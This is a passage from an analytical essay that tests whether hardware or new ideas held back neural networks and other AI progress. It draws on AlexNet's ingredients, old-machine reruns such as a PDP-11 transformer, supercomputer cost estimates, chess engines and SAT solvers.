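| Rectified linear unit (ReLU) | Replaces negative numbers with zero, instead of squeezing all numbers through an S-shaped function | 1969 in a model of vision, 2010 in deep learning |
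| GPU programmable with CUDA | Cuts the training time to less than a week | 2007 |
| ImageNet | Supplies labelled photographs | 2009 |
| Dropout | Switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them | 2012 |

The ReLU helps because backpropagation multiplies the error signal at every layer by the slope of the unit's function. The slope of the classic S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is never more than 1/4. Leaving aside the effect of the weights, ten such layers shrink the signal to at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size. The slope of a ReLU is 1 whenever its input is positive. In a test on small images, Krizhevsky's team found that a four-layer network reached a given training error six times faster with ReLUs than with an S-shaped function, the same gain as running it on a computer six times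 as fast.

Better starting weights are often counted among the missing pieces. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed in 2010 why they matter. Each number in a layer is a sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, so the variance (spread) of the layer's numbers is roughly n times the weight variance times the input variance. If n times the weight variance is 2, the signal's variance grows about a thousandfold over ten layers, and if it is 1/2, the variance shrinks by the same factor. The error signal sent backward during training grows or shrinks in the same way, depending on the layer's number of outputs, m. Glorot and Bengio proposed a weight variance of 2/(n + m) as a compromise between the two directions.

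AlexNet did not use this rule, and neither did Cireşan and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the same spring. But Cireşan's team drew their starting weights uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a variance of 0.00083. For one of their networks, which had nine hidden layers of 1,000 units, the rule gives 0.001. By habit or by trial, they had picked nearly the right value. Someone using the same GPU but a range ten times narrower might have concluded that deep networks do not learn.

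### The photographs

Fei-Fei Li began work on ImageNet in 2007, after noticing that vision programs did better with larger and more varied image collections. She was not thinking about neural networks or GPUs. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

Li's team took about 22,000 object names from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched the web for pictures of each. People then had to check every picture. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut that to two years, and the team could afford to have three people check each of the 14 million images in the final collection. The team presented the project in a conference poster session in 2009.

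The contest, which used a smaller set of images, started in 2010. Support vector machines won that year and the next, with only slight improvements. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms.

The release dates of CUDA and ImageNet count against premise 3 but don't refute it. CUDA was available from 2007 and ImageNet from 2009, yet the neural network that used both successfully did not appear until 2012. Still, three years is short compared with the 23 since 1989, and things moved very fast after the contest. Within months, Google had paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students had formed.

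### Which ingredients needed faster machines?

The ReLU is older than the microprocessor, so nobody needed a GPU to think of it. The rule for setting starting weights takes a few lines of algebra, and people could test it on small networks. Dropout needs only a few lines of code. All three could have come earlier. Judging by the dates, a shortage of ideas delayed neural networks as well as a shortage of compute.

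It is harder to say whether researchers with slow computers would have wanted dropout or the ReLU. Dropout prevents overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples instead of learning general patterns. Overfitting gets worse as networks grow, so a researcher whose computer can handle only a tiny network has less reason to look for a way to prevent it. Dropout also roughly doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed, and a delay like that is harder to accept on a slow computer. The ReLU's advantage in passing back the error signal matters most in networks with many layers, which few people were training.

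MIT FutureTech's 2026 essay *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* turns this into a general argument. With more compute and data, earlier researchers might have found the remaining algorithms sooner, because impressive results would have shown which directions were promising and drawn more people and money into the field. This is plausible for dropout, but almost any missing idea could be explained as a hidden shortage of hardware, which makes the pacing claim very difficult to refute. To be convincing, the argument needs cases where somebody found an idea by using a faster machine and could not reasonably have found it otherwise, and AlexNet's ingredients do not clearly include one.

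MIT FutureTech also argues that large datasets depend on progress in hardware, since the internet needs cheap computers and a huge number of users. ImageNet fits this argument well, because it relied on image search, millions of photographs that people had put online, and a website that could find workers around the world. However, these came from computers getting cheaper for everyone, so a laboratory in 1995 could not have got them by buying a faster machine for training. Li's project also needed somebody who thought a dataset of this size was worth making, a minority view at the time.

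### 16,000 cores and 12 graphics cards

The Google experiment that Hooker cites as an example of the wrong hardware also shows what more compute could not do. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos to see whether it would learn to recognise common objects. They suspected that long training times had forced earlier researchers to use networks and images too small for this. Their network had a billion weights and trained for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. One of its units responded to faces and could tell them from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other units responded to cats and human bodies.

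Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment with a similar network of 1.8 billion weights. They used three servers for a couple of days, each with two four-core processors and four GPUs, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. Their run took about six machine-days, compared with about 3,000 for Google's. Hooker gives their hardware as two CPU cores and four GPUs, which seems to be a garbled description of one server.

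Google's cluster was probably more powerful on paper, so raw speed does not explain the difference. The 12 GPUs could each do about a trillion FLOP per second. Google's 16,000 cores needed only 750 million each to match them, and an ordinary core of the time could do several times that. But Google's work was spread over 1,000 machines that had to keep exchanging data. Coates and colleagues calculated that sending one full set of weights between GPU servers over a standard network would take at least eight seconds, while a GPU needed only milliseconds per image to compute the changes to those weights. They bought much faster network connections and gave each GPU its own part of the model.

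They also had to reshape the network. Each unit looked at only a small window of the image, which made the weight matrix mostly zeros, and their first program ran at less than a third of the GPU's peak speed. They then arranged the units in blocks that shared the same window, so the GPU could process each block as an ordinary matrix multiplication. This raised the speed to between 700 and 900 billion FLOP per second. The corrected figures strengthen Hooker's point that the kind of hardware matters, but the GPUs needed a good deal of engineering to reach these speeds.

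Coates and colleagues then trained a network with 11 billion weights on 16 machines in about three days, but it did worse than the smaller network. Its best unit for faces scored 86.5%, down from 88.2%, and its best unit for cats scored 69.4%, down from 73.0%. They wrote that networks of this size might need new algorithms. So by 2013 a university group could afford more compute than it knew how to use, at least for learning without labels. AlexNet had done far more with 60 million weights and a large set of labelled photographs.

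### What the participants thought was missing

People who worked on neural networks before 2012 disagree about what held the networks back, and some have given different answers at different times.

Widrow and Lehr wrote in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (1990) that most researchers simulated their networks on serial computers (which do one thing at a time), whose limited speed kept the networks small. MIT FutureTech quotes this as evidence that hardware was the constraint, but leaves out the next part of the passage, which says that "even with small networks some surprisingly difficult problems have been tackled". Widrow and Lehr then list uses for networks with fewer than 150 units, such as generating speech and detecting undersea mines.

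Widrow and Lehr's account of their own laboratory at Stanford fits even less well with the claim that computing power sets the pace of ideas. In the 1960s, Bernard Widrow's group tried to find a way to train networks with several adjustable layers, failed, and moved to signal processing for 20 years. The group left because it lacked a learning rule, whereas Thompson and colleagues attribute the abandonment of much early work on neural networks to a lack of computing power. Paul Werbos published such a rule, backpropagation, in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but Widrow and Lehr say that it remained almost unknown, so a faster computer would not have helped researchers who hadn't heard of it.

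Hinton has explained several times why deep networks fell out of favour. In the abstract of *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, a talk that still recommended pre-training, he said that researchers could not get enough labelled data and found it difficult to optimise the weights. In an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed by VoiceTube, he said that datasets in the 1990s were quite small, that computers "weren't that fast", and that support vector machines worked a little better on small datasets. In later talks, he listed four faults: labelled datasets had been thousands of times too small, computers had been millions of times too slow, researchers had chosen the starting weights badly, and they had used the wrong non-linear function.

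All three versions of the list include data, but only two include speed. Half the items on the final list are ideas that needed no new hardware. The list was also made in hindsight. While Hinton was recommending pre-training as the cure for poor optimisation, Cireşan's team and AlexNet both did without it.

In a comment that Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled that in about 2011 progress in AI "felt constrained primarily by algorithms". He said he would not have been sure what to do with a computer ten times bigger. That changed for him in 2020 with the language model GPT-3, which showed that simply training a larger model improved results on many practical tasks.

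His memory is good evidence of how the field felt, but weaker evidence of what was holding it back. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues had already used a computer 40 times faster simply to train a bigger network for longer. Most researchers did not see this as an option, perhaps because they had never been able to watch it work on their own machines. On the other hand, the 11-billion-weight network, which is the kind of thing someone might have tried with Karpathy's bigger computer, was disappointing.

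For handwritten digits, hardware was nearly the last thing missing, along with the belief that a long training run was worth trying. Photographs also needed ImageNet, and the last ingredient to arrive was an idea, dropout. The Toronto team reported that their network overfitted badly without dropout, but they gave no error rate for that version, so it is unclear whether AlexNet would still have won. Premise 2 holds up reasonably well here if compute and data count together. The narrower claim that compute alone determined the timing fits the digits much better than the photographs.

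## Could the breakthroughs have been made on older computers?

If some of the missing ingredients were ideas, such as dropout, we can ask what researchers could have done with them on the computers they already had. Some people have tested this by running a later method on an old machine, or by repeating an old experiment with later methods. Others have calculated how long an old computer would have needed for a famous training run, or what a present-day model would have cost on it. All of these attempts start from a method already known to work, so they are better evidence of what a machine could do than of what its users could have discovered.

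### A transformer on a PDP-11

Damien Boureille, a programmer, trained a small transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer from the 1970s. The network has 1,216 weights and learns to reverse a list of eight digits. The task suits attention because each digit's new position depends only on its old one. Boureille, writing as dbrll, reports in *ATTN/11* (2026) that the network got every digit right after 350 training steps, which took five and a half minutes. The program used about 19 of the machine's 32 kilobytes of memory.

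The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours, with 1,500 steps of 15 seconds each. Boureille first reduced the number of steps by changing the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The rate had been 0.01 everywhere. Raising it to 0.08 for the attention weights and lowering it to 0.0025 for the output layer cut the steps to 600 and the time to about two and a half hours. Modern programs usually adjust these rates automatically with a method called Adam, but Adam stores two extra numbers for every weight, and each update needs a square root and a division, which are slow on a PDP-11.

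Boureille then rewrote the program in assembly language, the machine's own instructions. The new version stored fractions as whole numbers, in units of 1/256 for the network's predictions and 1/32,768 for the much smaller corrections calculated by backpropagation. It also looked up exponentials in a precomputed table of 256 values, so each one took a single instruction. A step now took just under a second, and the network needed 350 of them. Each step was 16 times faster and there were about a quarter as many, so the whole job ran about 70 times faster on the same computer. That is as large as the best speed-up that Raina and colleagues got from a GPU in 2009.

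The machine could therefore have trained a transformer in the 1970s, and even the slow version would have finished overnight. But Boureille already knew that the design worked, and first tested the arithmetic on a modern computer with some help from AI tools. Someone without that knowledge would have had to choose the learning rates by trial and error, with each trial taking several hours.

It is also hard to see why anyone would have continued. A few lines of ordinary code can reverse eight digits, and success at this would not have suggested that a much larger version could write an essay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11*, the retired Windows developer Dave Plummer repeated the training in about three and a half minutes on a faster PDP-11/44, and said that "the essential act of learning is already here fully in miniature". He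 is right about the procedure, but only people who have seen the large models can recognise that it was the start of something important.

### The digit reader of 1989

Reading handwritten digits is a better test because it was useful work. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network with about 9,760 weights to read digits from zip codes. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits. When Karpathy rebuilt the network on a laptop in 2022, training took about 90 seconds. He could not get the original images, so he used shrunken MNIST digits, and his version made 82 errors. He then added methods developed after 1989 one at a time, keeping each as he added the next.

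| Change | Passes through the training data | Errors on 2,007 digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (1989 method) | 23 | 82 |
| Different formula for measuring error | 23 | 87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, with ReLUs | 80 | 32 |

With the new error formula, the network got all 7,291 training digits right but did slightly worse on new ones, a clear case of overfitting. Differences of five or ten errors could be due to chance. The first large improvement came from shifting the images, which takes no theory and hardly any code. Dropout helped further. Karpathy found that neither switching to ReLUs alone nor training the original network for longer made a substantial difference.

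The improved version took nearly four times as long to train, or almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation by Karpathy's estimate. All five runs in the table would have taken about four weeks. A laboratory in 1989 could therefore have cut its errors by about 60% on the computer it already had, with time for a modest amount of trial and error. This suggests that missing ideas did limit progress for this task and this size of network.

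More data also helped. With 50,000 training digits, about seven times as many, the 1989 method made 54 errors, and the later methods brought that down to 24. Karpathy concludes that a bigger dataset would have worked well in 1989 without making the finished network any slower to use. But training would have taken the 1989 workstation about three months, because he made 100 passes over the larger set, processing about 30 times as many examples as in the original run.

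After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He also tried a tiny transformer for images, with about as many weights and calculations as the convolutional network, but could not get it to match the older design. A researcher who tried this in 1989 would have had good reason to drop the idea. Karpathy concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the system further.

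### Today's models at yesterday's prices

Nobody can rerun large models on old machines, so they need a different kind of test. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) asked how big a training run the GTX 580, the graphics card used to train AlexNet, could have supported. Their simulator models how fast GPUs calculate and how long they take to exchange data to estimate when adding more cards stops being efficient. They found that about 16 million cards could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, which they describe as enough for a model as big as GPT-4. At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion.

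The arithmetic is plausible. At peak speed for three months, 16 million cards would do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would have to average half that speed for the plan to work. Some of the inputs are guesses, including the network delays, and the price covers only the cards. Even so, the cards would cost only about 12 times the $400 million that Erdil and Besiroglu give for the GPUs OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

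MIT FutureTech estimated what 10²⁶ FLOP, its figure for a current Claude Opus model, would cost on three generations of hardware. The oldest was ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer that the US Army acquired in 1946, and another was Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012.

| Hardware | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 dollars | Fall in cost from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | about $9 billion trillion | |
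| Titan, 2012 | $12 billion | about 720 billion-fold |
| Rented H100 GPUs, 2026 | $105 million | 114-fold |

The essay gives the first fall as 719 trillion-fold, which is a thousand times too large. Its inputs for ENIAC are a construction cost of $487,000, nine years of electricity at 150 kilowatts, and 500 FLOP per second. After adjusting for inflation, these give $8.6 billion trillion, and dividing that by $12 billion gives about 719 billion. The same error affects a later comparison, which puts the gain from ENIAC to Titan at more than 6 trillion times the gain since, instead of about 6 billion times.

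Even the corrected comparison is misleading, because it compares a 66-year period with a 14-year one. On the essay's own figures, the cost of a calculation fell by about 34% a year from ENIAC to Titan and by about 29% a year from Titan to the H100s. That is only a slight slowdown, although the essay describes efficiency gains since 2012 as minimal. Its point about spending is better supported. By its figures, investment grew by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year before 2012 and 4.3 a year afterwards, and the later rate is much faster than the fall in costs.

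The $12 billion Titan figure covers about 67 machines, which would have to run for their full seven-year lives to finish. Finishing in three months would have taken nearly 1,900 Titans.

These estimates show that no idea could have made a model of this size possible in 1946, when the calculation would have cost tens of millions of times today's world economic output. By 2012 a government or a very large company could have paid for it, but the transformer was still five years away, and nobody had good evidence that spending billions of dollars on one network would be worthwhile. The estimates also assume present-day methods, so they don't establish the least compute that any method would need to do the same things.

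### AlexNet in 1997

AlexNet is a good middle case, since it needed only a modest amount of calculation. Krizhevsky's two cards had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second each, or about 3.2 trillion together. They trained the network in about 5.5 days, so a computer with a peak of one trillion would need

5.5 days × 3.16 ≈ 17 days

if it ran at the same share of its peak. We can estimate that share. AlexNet needs about 1.4 billion FLOP to process an image and roughly three times as much to learn from it. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes, the total is about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the cards averaged about 30% of their peak speed.

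A computer like this did exist in 1997. Intel built ASCI Red for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. It had 9,216 Pentium Pro processors in 85 cabinets, according to Mattson and Henry's *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*. TOP500's *ASCI Red* lists its peak speed as 1.83 trillion FLOP per second and its measured speed on a standard set of linear equations as 1.34 trillion. At the peak speed, training AlexNet would take about nine and a half days instead of 17.

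Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer* gives the price of ASCI Red as $55 million, while Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) reported a $46 million agreement. Krizhevsky's graphics cards cost about $500 each at release. Spread over five years of use, the $55 million price works out to about $290,000 for nine and a half days on ASCI Red, before electricity and staff. That is a lot for one experiment, but many scientific projects cost more.

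Fitting AlexNet into ASCI Red's memory would have been awkward. The machine had 594 gigabytes in total, far more than AlexNet needed, but that memory was divided among more than 4,500 nodes (pairs of processors) with 128 megabytes each. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, and training also needs memory for the corrections to those weights. No single node could have held the network, so programmers would have had to split each copy over several nodes and train many hundreds of copies together on different images.

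When many copies train together, they have to combine their corrections after each batch, so using more copies means using larger batches. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found that existing methods lost accuracy on AlexNet once a batch exceeded 1,024 images. With batches of 4,096, AlexNet's top guess was right only 53.1% of the time, against a target of 58%. On ASCI Red, a batch of 1,024 would have given each copy an image or two at a time.

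On a modern GPU, such small pieces of work would leave most of the chip waiting for data. This was less of a problem for ASCI Red. By Mattson and Henry's figures, a node could do 400 million FLOP per second and read 533 million bytes per second from memory, so it needed less than one calculation per byte to stay busy, compared with about 208 for the Rubin. The links between nodes were also fast for their time. They could carry 240 megabytes in under a second, while the calculations for a batch of 1,024 would take about eight seconds, so the plan works in theory.

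Parallel computers of the 1990s often did much worse in practice. In an exchange with Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Moravec recalled trying to move a robot mapping program to a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors in 1992. He tried half a dozen arrangements, but the processors were slow to exchange data and he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS for the workstation on his desk. Training AlexNet needs more regular calculations than that program did, and You and colleagues trained a modified version in 11 minutes on 1,024 CPUs. But they did this in 2017, using a new method for setting each layer's learning rate that allowed batches of 32,000 images.

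A researcher in 1997 who had the program would also have needed the photographs, because ImageNet did not exist until 2009. ASCI Red's two one-terabyte disk systems could easily have stored the dataset, which takes up only about 27 gigabytes as compressed files.

A graduate student could not have gotten access to ASCI Red, either. The US government paid for it so that it could maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions. In his reply to Hanson, Moravec said that most supercomputers were in weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency, and that all the money spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious one. McCarthy and others had also taught generations of students that they did not need such machines.

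### A university cluster in 2000

A cluster built by neural network researchers provides a check on this calculation. *92¢ /MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards, 2019) describes how they linked 98 ordinary dual-processor PCs at the Australian National University in about 2000, at a total cost of $150,913. The cluster sustained 163 billion FLOP per second while training a neural network. At that speed, AlexNet's 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would take about 33 days.

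The cluster's network cables would have been too slow for this plan. The team's neural network had 1.73 million weights, and even with specially written software, the cluster needed 4.9 seconds to gather one set of corrections from all the processors. AlexNet has about 35 times as many weights, so each round would have taken nearly three minutes. Training in batches of 1,024 images would have required about 105,000 rounds, adding roughly 200 days and bringing the total training time to about eight months. The team could not afford faster network equipment.

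To keep communication within this limit, the researchers combined the corrections to their own network only about once per pass through the data, whereas AlexNet's weights changed after every small batch. Their choice suited the cluster well but took them away from the method that later succeeded.

Aberdeen and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 480 units to recognise 3,203 printed Japanese characters. They expanded 168,000 scanned characters to more than 9 million by blurring, shifting and thickening them. The best error rate was 33% overall and 5% on the most common characters, which made up 40% of the data. Further training reduced errors on the common characters but greatly increased them on the rare ones. They attributed this to overfitting, since some characters had only one or two original examples.

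So by 2000 a university group could afford a lot of computation and still get a mediocre result. A shortage of training examples explains much of this. The group also trained a shallow, fully connected network, although convolutional networks were more than ten years old by then, so someone with the same cluster and better methods might well have done much more.

### One run or a year of runs

These examples support a reasonable case that ideas were the bottleneck. The PDP-11 could train a transformer, the 1989 workstation could have made far fewer mistakes, and the arithmetic for AlexNet could have been done 15 years earlier. In *Basic Questions*, McCarthy still held the strong version of this view, which he had put to Moravec in 1976, and applied it even to 30-year-old computers.

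The usual reply is that these examples count only the computing needed for a single run. Researchers without the recipe have to search for it, and that takes many more runs, including all the ones that fail. Hsu (2025) says in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum, that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. That is enough time for about 66 full training runs on two cards, or more if he stopped the bad ones early.

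If the cards were busy all year, the same search would have taken all of ASCI Red about 630 days. At the rate used above, it would have cost $19 million, compared with $290,000 for the single successful run. A weapons laboratory might have lent its supercomputer for ten days, but probably not for 21 months, and especially not to a student with an unfashionable idea. These figures cover only Krizhevsky's part of the search. To reach thousands of failed runs, we would have to include the decades of work by other groups that gave him his starting point.

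Companies that already know how to train a good model also spend most of their compute looking for better methods. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments, though some went to other work such as generating training data. A competitor who learned what worked could repeat it for a fraction of the cost, and someone rerunning a famous experiment on an old machine has the same advantage.

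The published experiments behind a single idea can take fairly little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute behind each of 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Nine needed almost no calculation, mostly because they were faster ways of getting exactly the same result, although testing them could still take a lot of hardware.

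Barnett estimates that the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or nearly 90 times as much computation as training AlexNet. ASCI Red, the fastest computer in the world in 1997, would have needed more than two years to run them at 30% of its peak speed. So Google's team probably could not have developed the transformer the same way in 1997.

As Barnett points out, these totals leave out unpublished failed experiments and the earlier work each idea built on, so the true amounts of compute were higher, perhaps much higher. However, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. They could have tested ideas on smaller networks and abandoned weak ones sooner, so the compute actually used is not the minimum needed. This works only if results on small networks are a good guide to results on large ones.

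In 1998 the economist Hanson asked Moravec why, if computing power sets the pace of AI, the field should not dismiss nearly all its researchers and give supercomputers to the few who remain. Moravec replied with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would not have enough computing power to match a human until year 20. If the field kept only ten of them and spent the savings on computers, those ten would have enough power by year 14. Yet Moravec did not think they would succeed by then, because he believed that many contributions depend on luck and that ten people could not do enough trial and error.

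Moravec still thought that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, but his answer implies that we should look for when fast computers became cheap enough for many people to use. Cheap machines create many more chances of a breakthrough than a single fast machine in a weapons laboratory, because thousands of people can try things that their supervisors would never pay for. For AlexNet, the important date is therefore about 2010, when a student could buy more than a trillion FLOP per second for $500 and keep it running for a year.

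## What happens when new programs run on old machines and old programs on new ones?

Chess programs and logic solvers allow a real experiment, whereas for AlexNet we could only calculate what an old computer might have done. Programs from different decades play the same game or solve the same problems, and many run on both old and new machines. A tester can run an old and a new program on an old and a new machine, in all four combinations, and see how much of the improvement comes from the program and how much from the machine.

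### Why the parts don't add up

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano divided progress in chess programs into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to know how much extra research effort speeds up software, and the third part makes this harder to measure.

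Chess search shows why. A player usually has 30 to 40 legal moves, so the number of possible continuations grows rapidly as a program looks further ahead. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that a classic method of skipping lines that cannot affect the choice reduces the effective number of moves at each turn to about 6. Later programs also search unpromising moves less deeply, which brings the number below 2 but can cause them to miss things.

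If we take 2 as a round figure, looking d turns ahead takes about 6ᵈ positions with the classic method and 2ᵈ with the later one, a saving of a factor of 3ᵈ. That is 729 at six turns and about 530,000 at twelve, so the benefit of the new software depends on how far ahead we want it to look. The benefit of faster hardware also depends on the software. A computer ten times as fast lets the classic method look about 1.3 turns further ahead and the later method about 3.3.

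Christiano proposed two matches to separate these effects. The first measures how little of the old machine's compute the new program needs to beat the old program. The second measures how much compute the old program needs to beat the new program running on its usual modern machine. Suppose the new program needs 1% of the old machine's compute, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's. Software has then improved 100-fold by the first measure and 10,000-fold by the second, and the 100-fold difference between them comes from adaptation to bigger computers.

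### Stockfish on a 486

hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had already done something close to the first match. The program was Stockfish 8, released in 2016, before Stockfish used neural networks. hippke limited how many positions it could examine, played thousands of games between faster and slower versions, and used published speed tests to match each limit to a real computer.

Chess strength is measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% in games between them. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 on a modern computer. It was still rated about 3,000 at the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a home computer from 1997. It fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at roughly the speed of a 100 MHz 486 from 1994.

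Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. Judging by hippke's figures for slightly slower and faster chips, the 486 would have examined a few thousand. hippke put the widest gap between Stockfish 8 and the home computer programs of the day at just over ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The gap was smaller on the 386 computers of the 1980s, which were too slow for any program to do much.

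The exact date is uncertain, partly because hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. Old chips also examined less than half as many positions per million instructions as new ones, which would move the date by a year or two. The comparison with Kasparov is even looser, because programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs, and Stockfish's developers warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare.

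The slowed-down program held up so well partly because each doubling of compute adds less strength than the one before. In a test of another program, Houdini 3, going from about 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while going from about 2 million to 4 million added 79. For Stockfish 8 at full speed, hippke found that a doubling added only 14 points. A tester in *Stockfish 8*, a discussion on the chess programming forum TalkChess, put the gain at about 90 in fast games. Chance may explain part of the difference, since hippke's figure came from just 100 games.

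Because this curve is uncertain, so is any estimate of how much of the gain came from hardware and how much from software. In a comment on Christiano's post, hippke guessed that about 70% of the gain over 25 years came from software. Hippke attributed 700 points to eight years of changes to Stockfish and 375 points to faster computers, at 70 points per doubling of computing power. But hippke also estimated that computing power grew 400-fold over those years. At 70 points per doubling, a gain of 375 points corresponds to 40-fold growth, while 400-fold growth would be worth about 600 points, which makes the split nearly even.

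Researchers had to guess at the same curve before Deep Blue existed. According to Regan, Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. That same year, the team that went on to build Deep Blue forecast that deeper search would take their machine to a rating of 3,400. Regan places the actual result between the two forecasts. More hardware did produce a machine that beat Kasparov, but it added fewer rating points than its advocates had expected.

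Neural chess programs lose more strength on slow hardware than conventional ones do. hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a neural network, would be rated about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the compute. Some larger networks might not run on such machines.

### A phone against a desktop

Albert Silver, an editor at the chess company ChessBase, had heard two strong players say that chess programs had improved over the previous ten years only because computers had. In *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014), he tested this by running Komodo 8, a leading program of 2014, on a phone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program of 2006, on a desktop about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two.

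Six games is a small sample. If the programs were evenly matched, with wins, draws and losses equally likely, Komodo would do at least this well about 4% of the time. Silver also measured the 50-fold speed difference by running Komodo on both devices, and an older program may gain less from a new processor. Still, eight years of better software seem to have outweighed the difference in speed.

Some chess programmers would give hardware most of the credit. In *Hardware vs Software*, another TalkChess discussion, one of them predicted that modern programs would be hundreds of points weaker on old machines. The prediction was right, since Stockfish 8 lost about 400 points at 1997 speeds. But the 1997 programs were even weaker on the same machines, so the result doesn't settle the argument.

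### Twenty years of logic solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old and new SAT solvers on both old and new computers. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The team gave each solver 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each, on a Pentium III from 1999 and a server from 2019. The table gives the number of problems solved.

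| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | **53** | **80** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | **94** | **191** |

New solvers on the old machine did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new machine. But the two groups tie at 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group could solve. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

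From an average of 53 problems, the new machine alone adds 27 and the new solvers alone add 41, which sum to 68. Using both adds 138. About half of the improvement therefore appears only when the new solvers run on the new machine, and there is no neutral way to divide that half between hardware and ideas.

The solvers' rankings also change with the machine. MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, is the best of the six on the new machine but the worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its data structures and tuning for modern hardware were the reason, but had no firm explanation. Among the three older solvers, siege is last on the old machine and first on the new one. Someone comparing those three on the 1999 machine would have had good reason to drop siege, even though it gained the most from faster computers. The rankings of some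 neural network methods change in the same way.

Donald Knuth's solvers allow a cleaner comparison because he wrote them all in the same style. His version of the standard early-1990s method, which tries values and backtracks when it hits a contradiction, solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one. His version of its successor, which also learns a new rule from each contradiction, solved 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. The older method gained nothing from 20 years of hardware progress on these problems until Knuth's program also simplified the formulas beforehand, which raised its score on the new machine to 45.

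The near-tie between hardware and software depends on the choice of problems. The team picked problems that were hard enough to challenge modern solvers but not hopeless for old solvers or old machines. Harder problems could have left both mixed combinations solving almost none, and easy ones would have hidden the differences.

### Multiplying the gains

For programs that solve optimisation problems, such as planning delivery routes, people often multiply the speed-up from software by the speed-up from hardware. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) multiplies an estimated 780,000-fold gain from software since 1991 by a 570,000-fold gain from hardware since 1993, for a total of about 450 billion. Multiplying works only if new machines speed up old and new software equally, and if the software gain is the same for problems of every size. The chess arithmetic and the SAT results both give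 reasons to doubt these assumptions.

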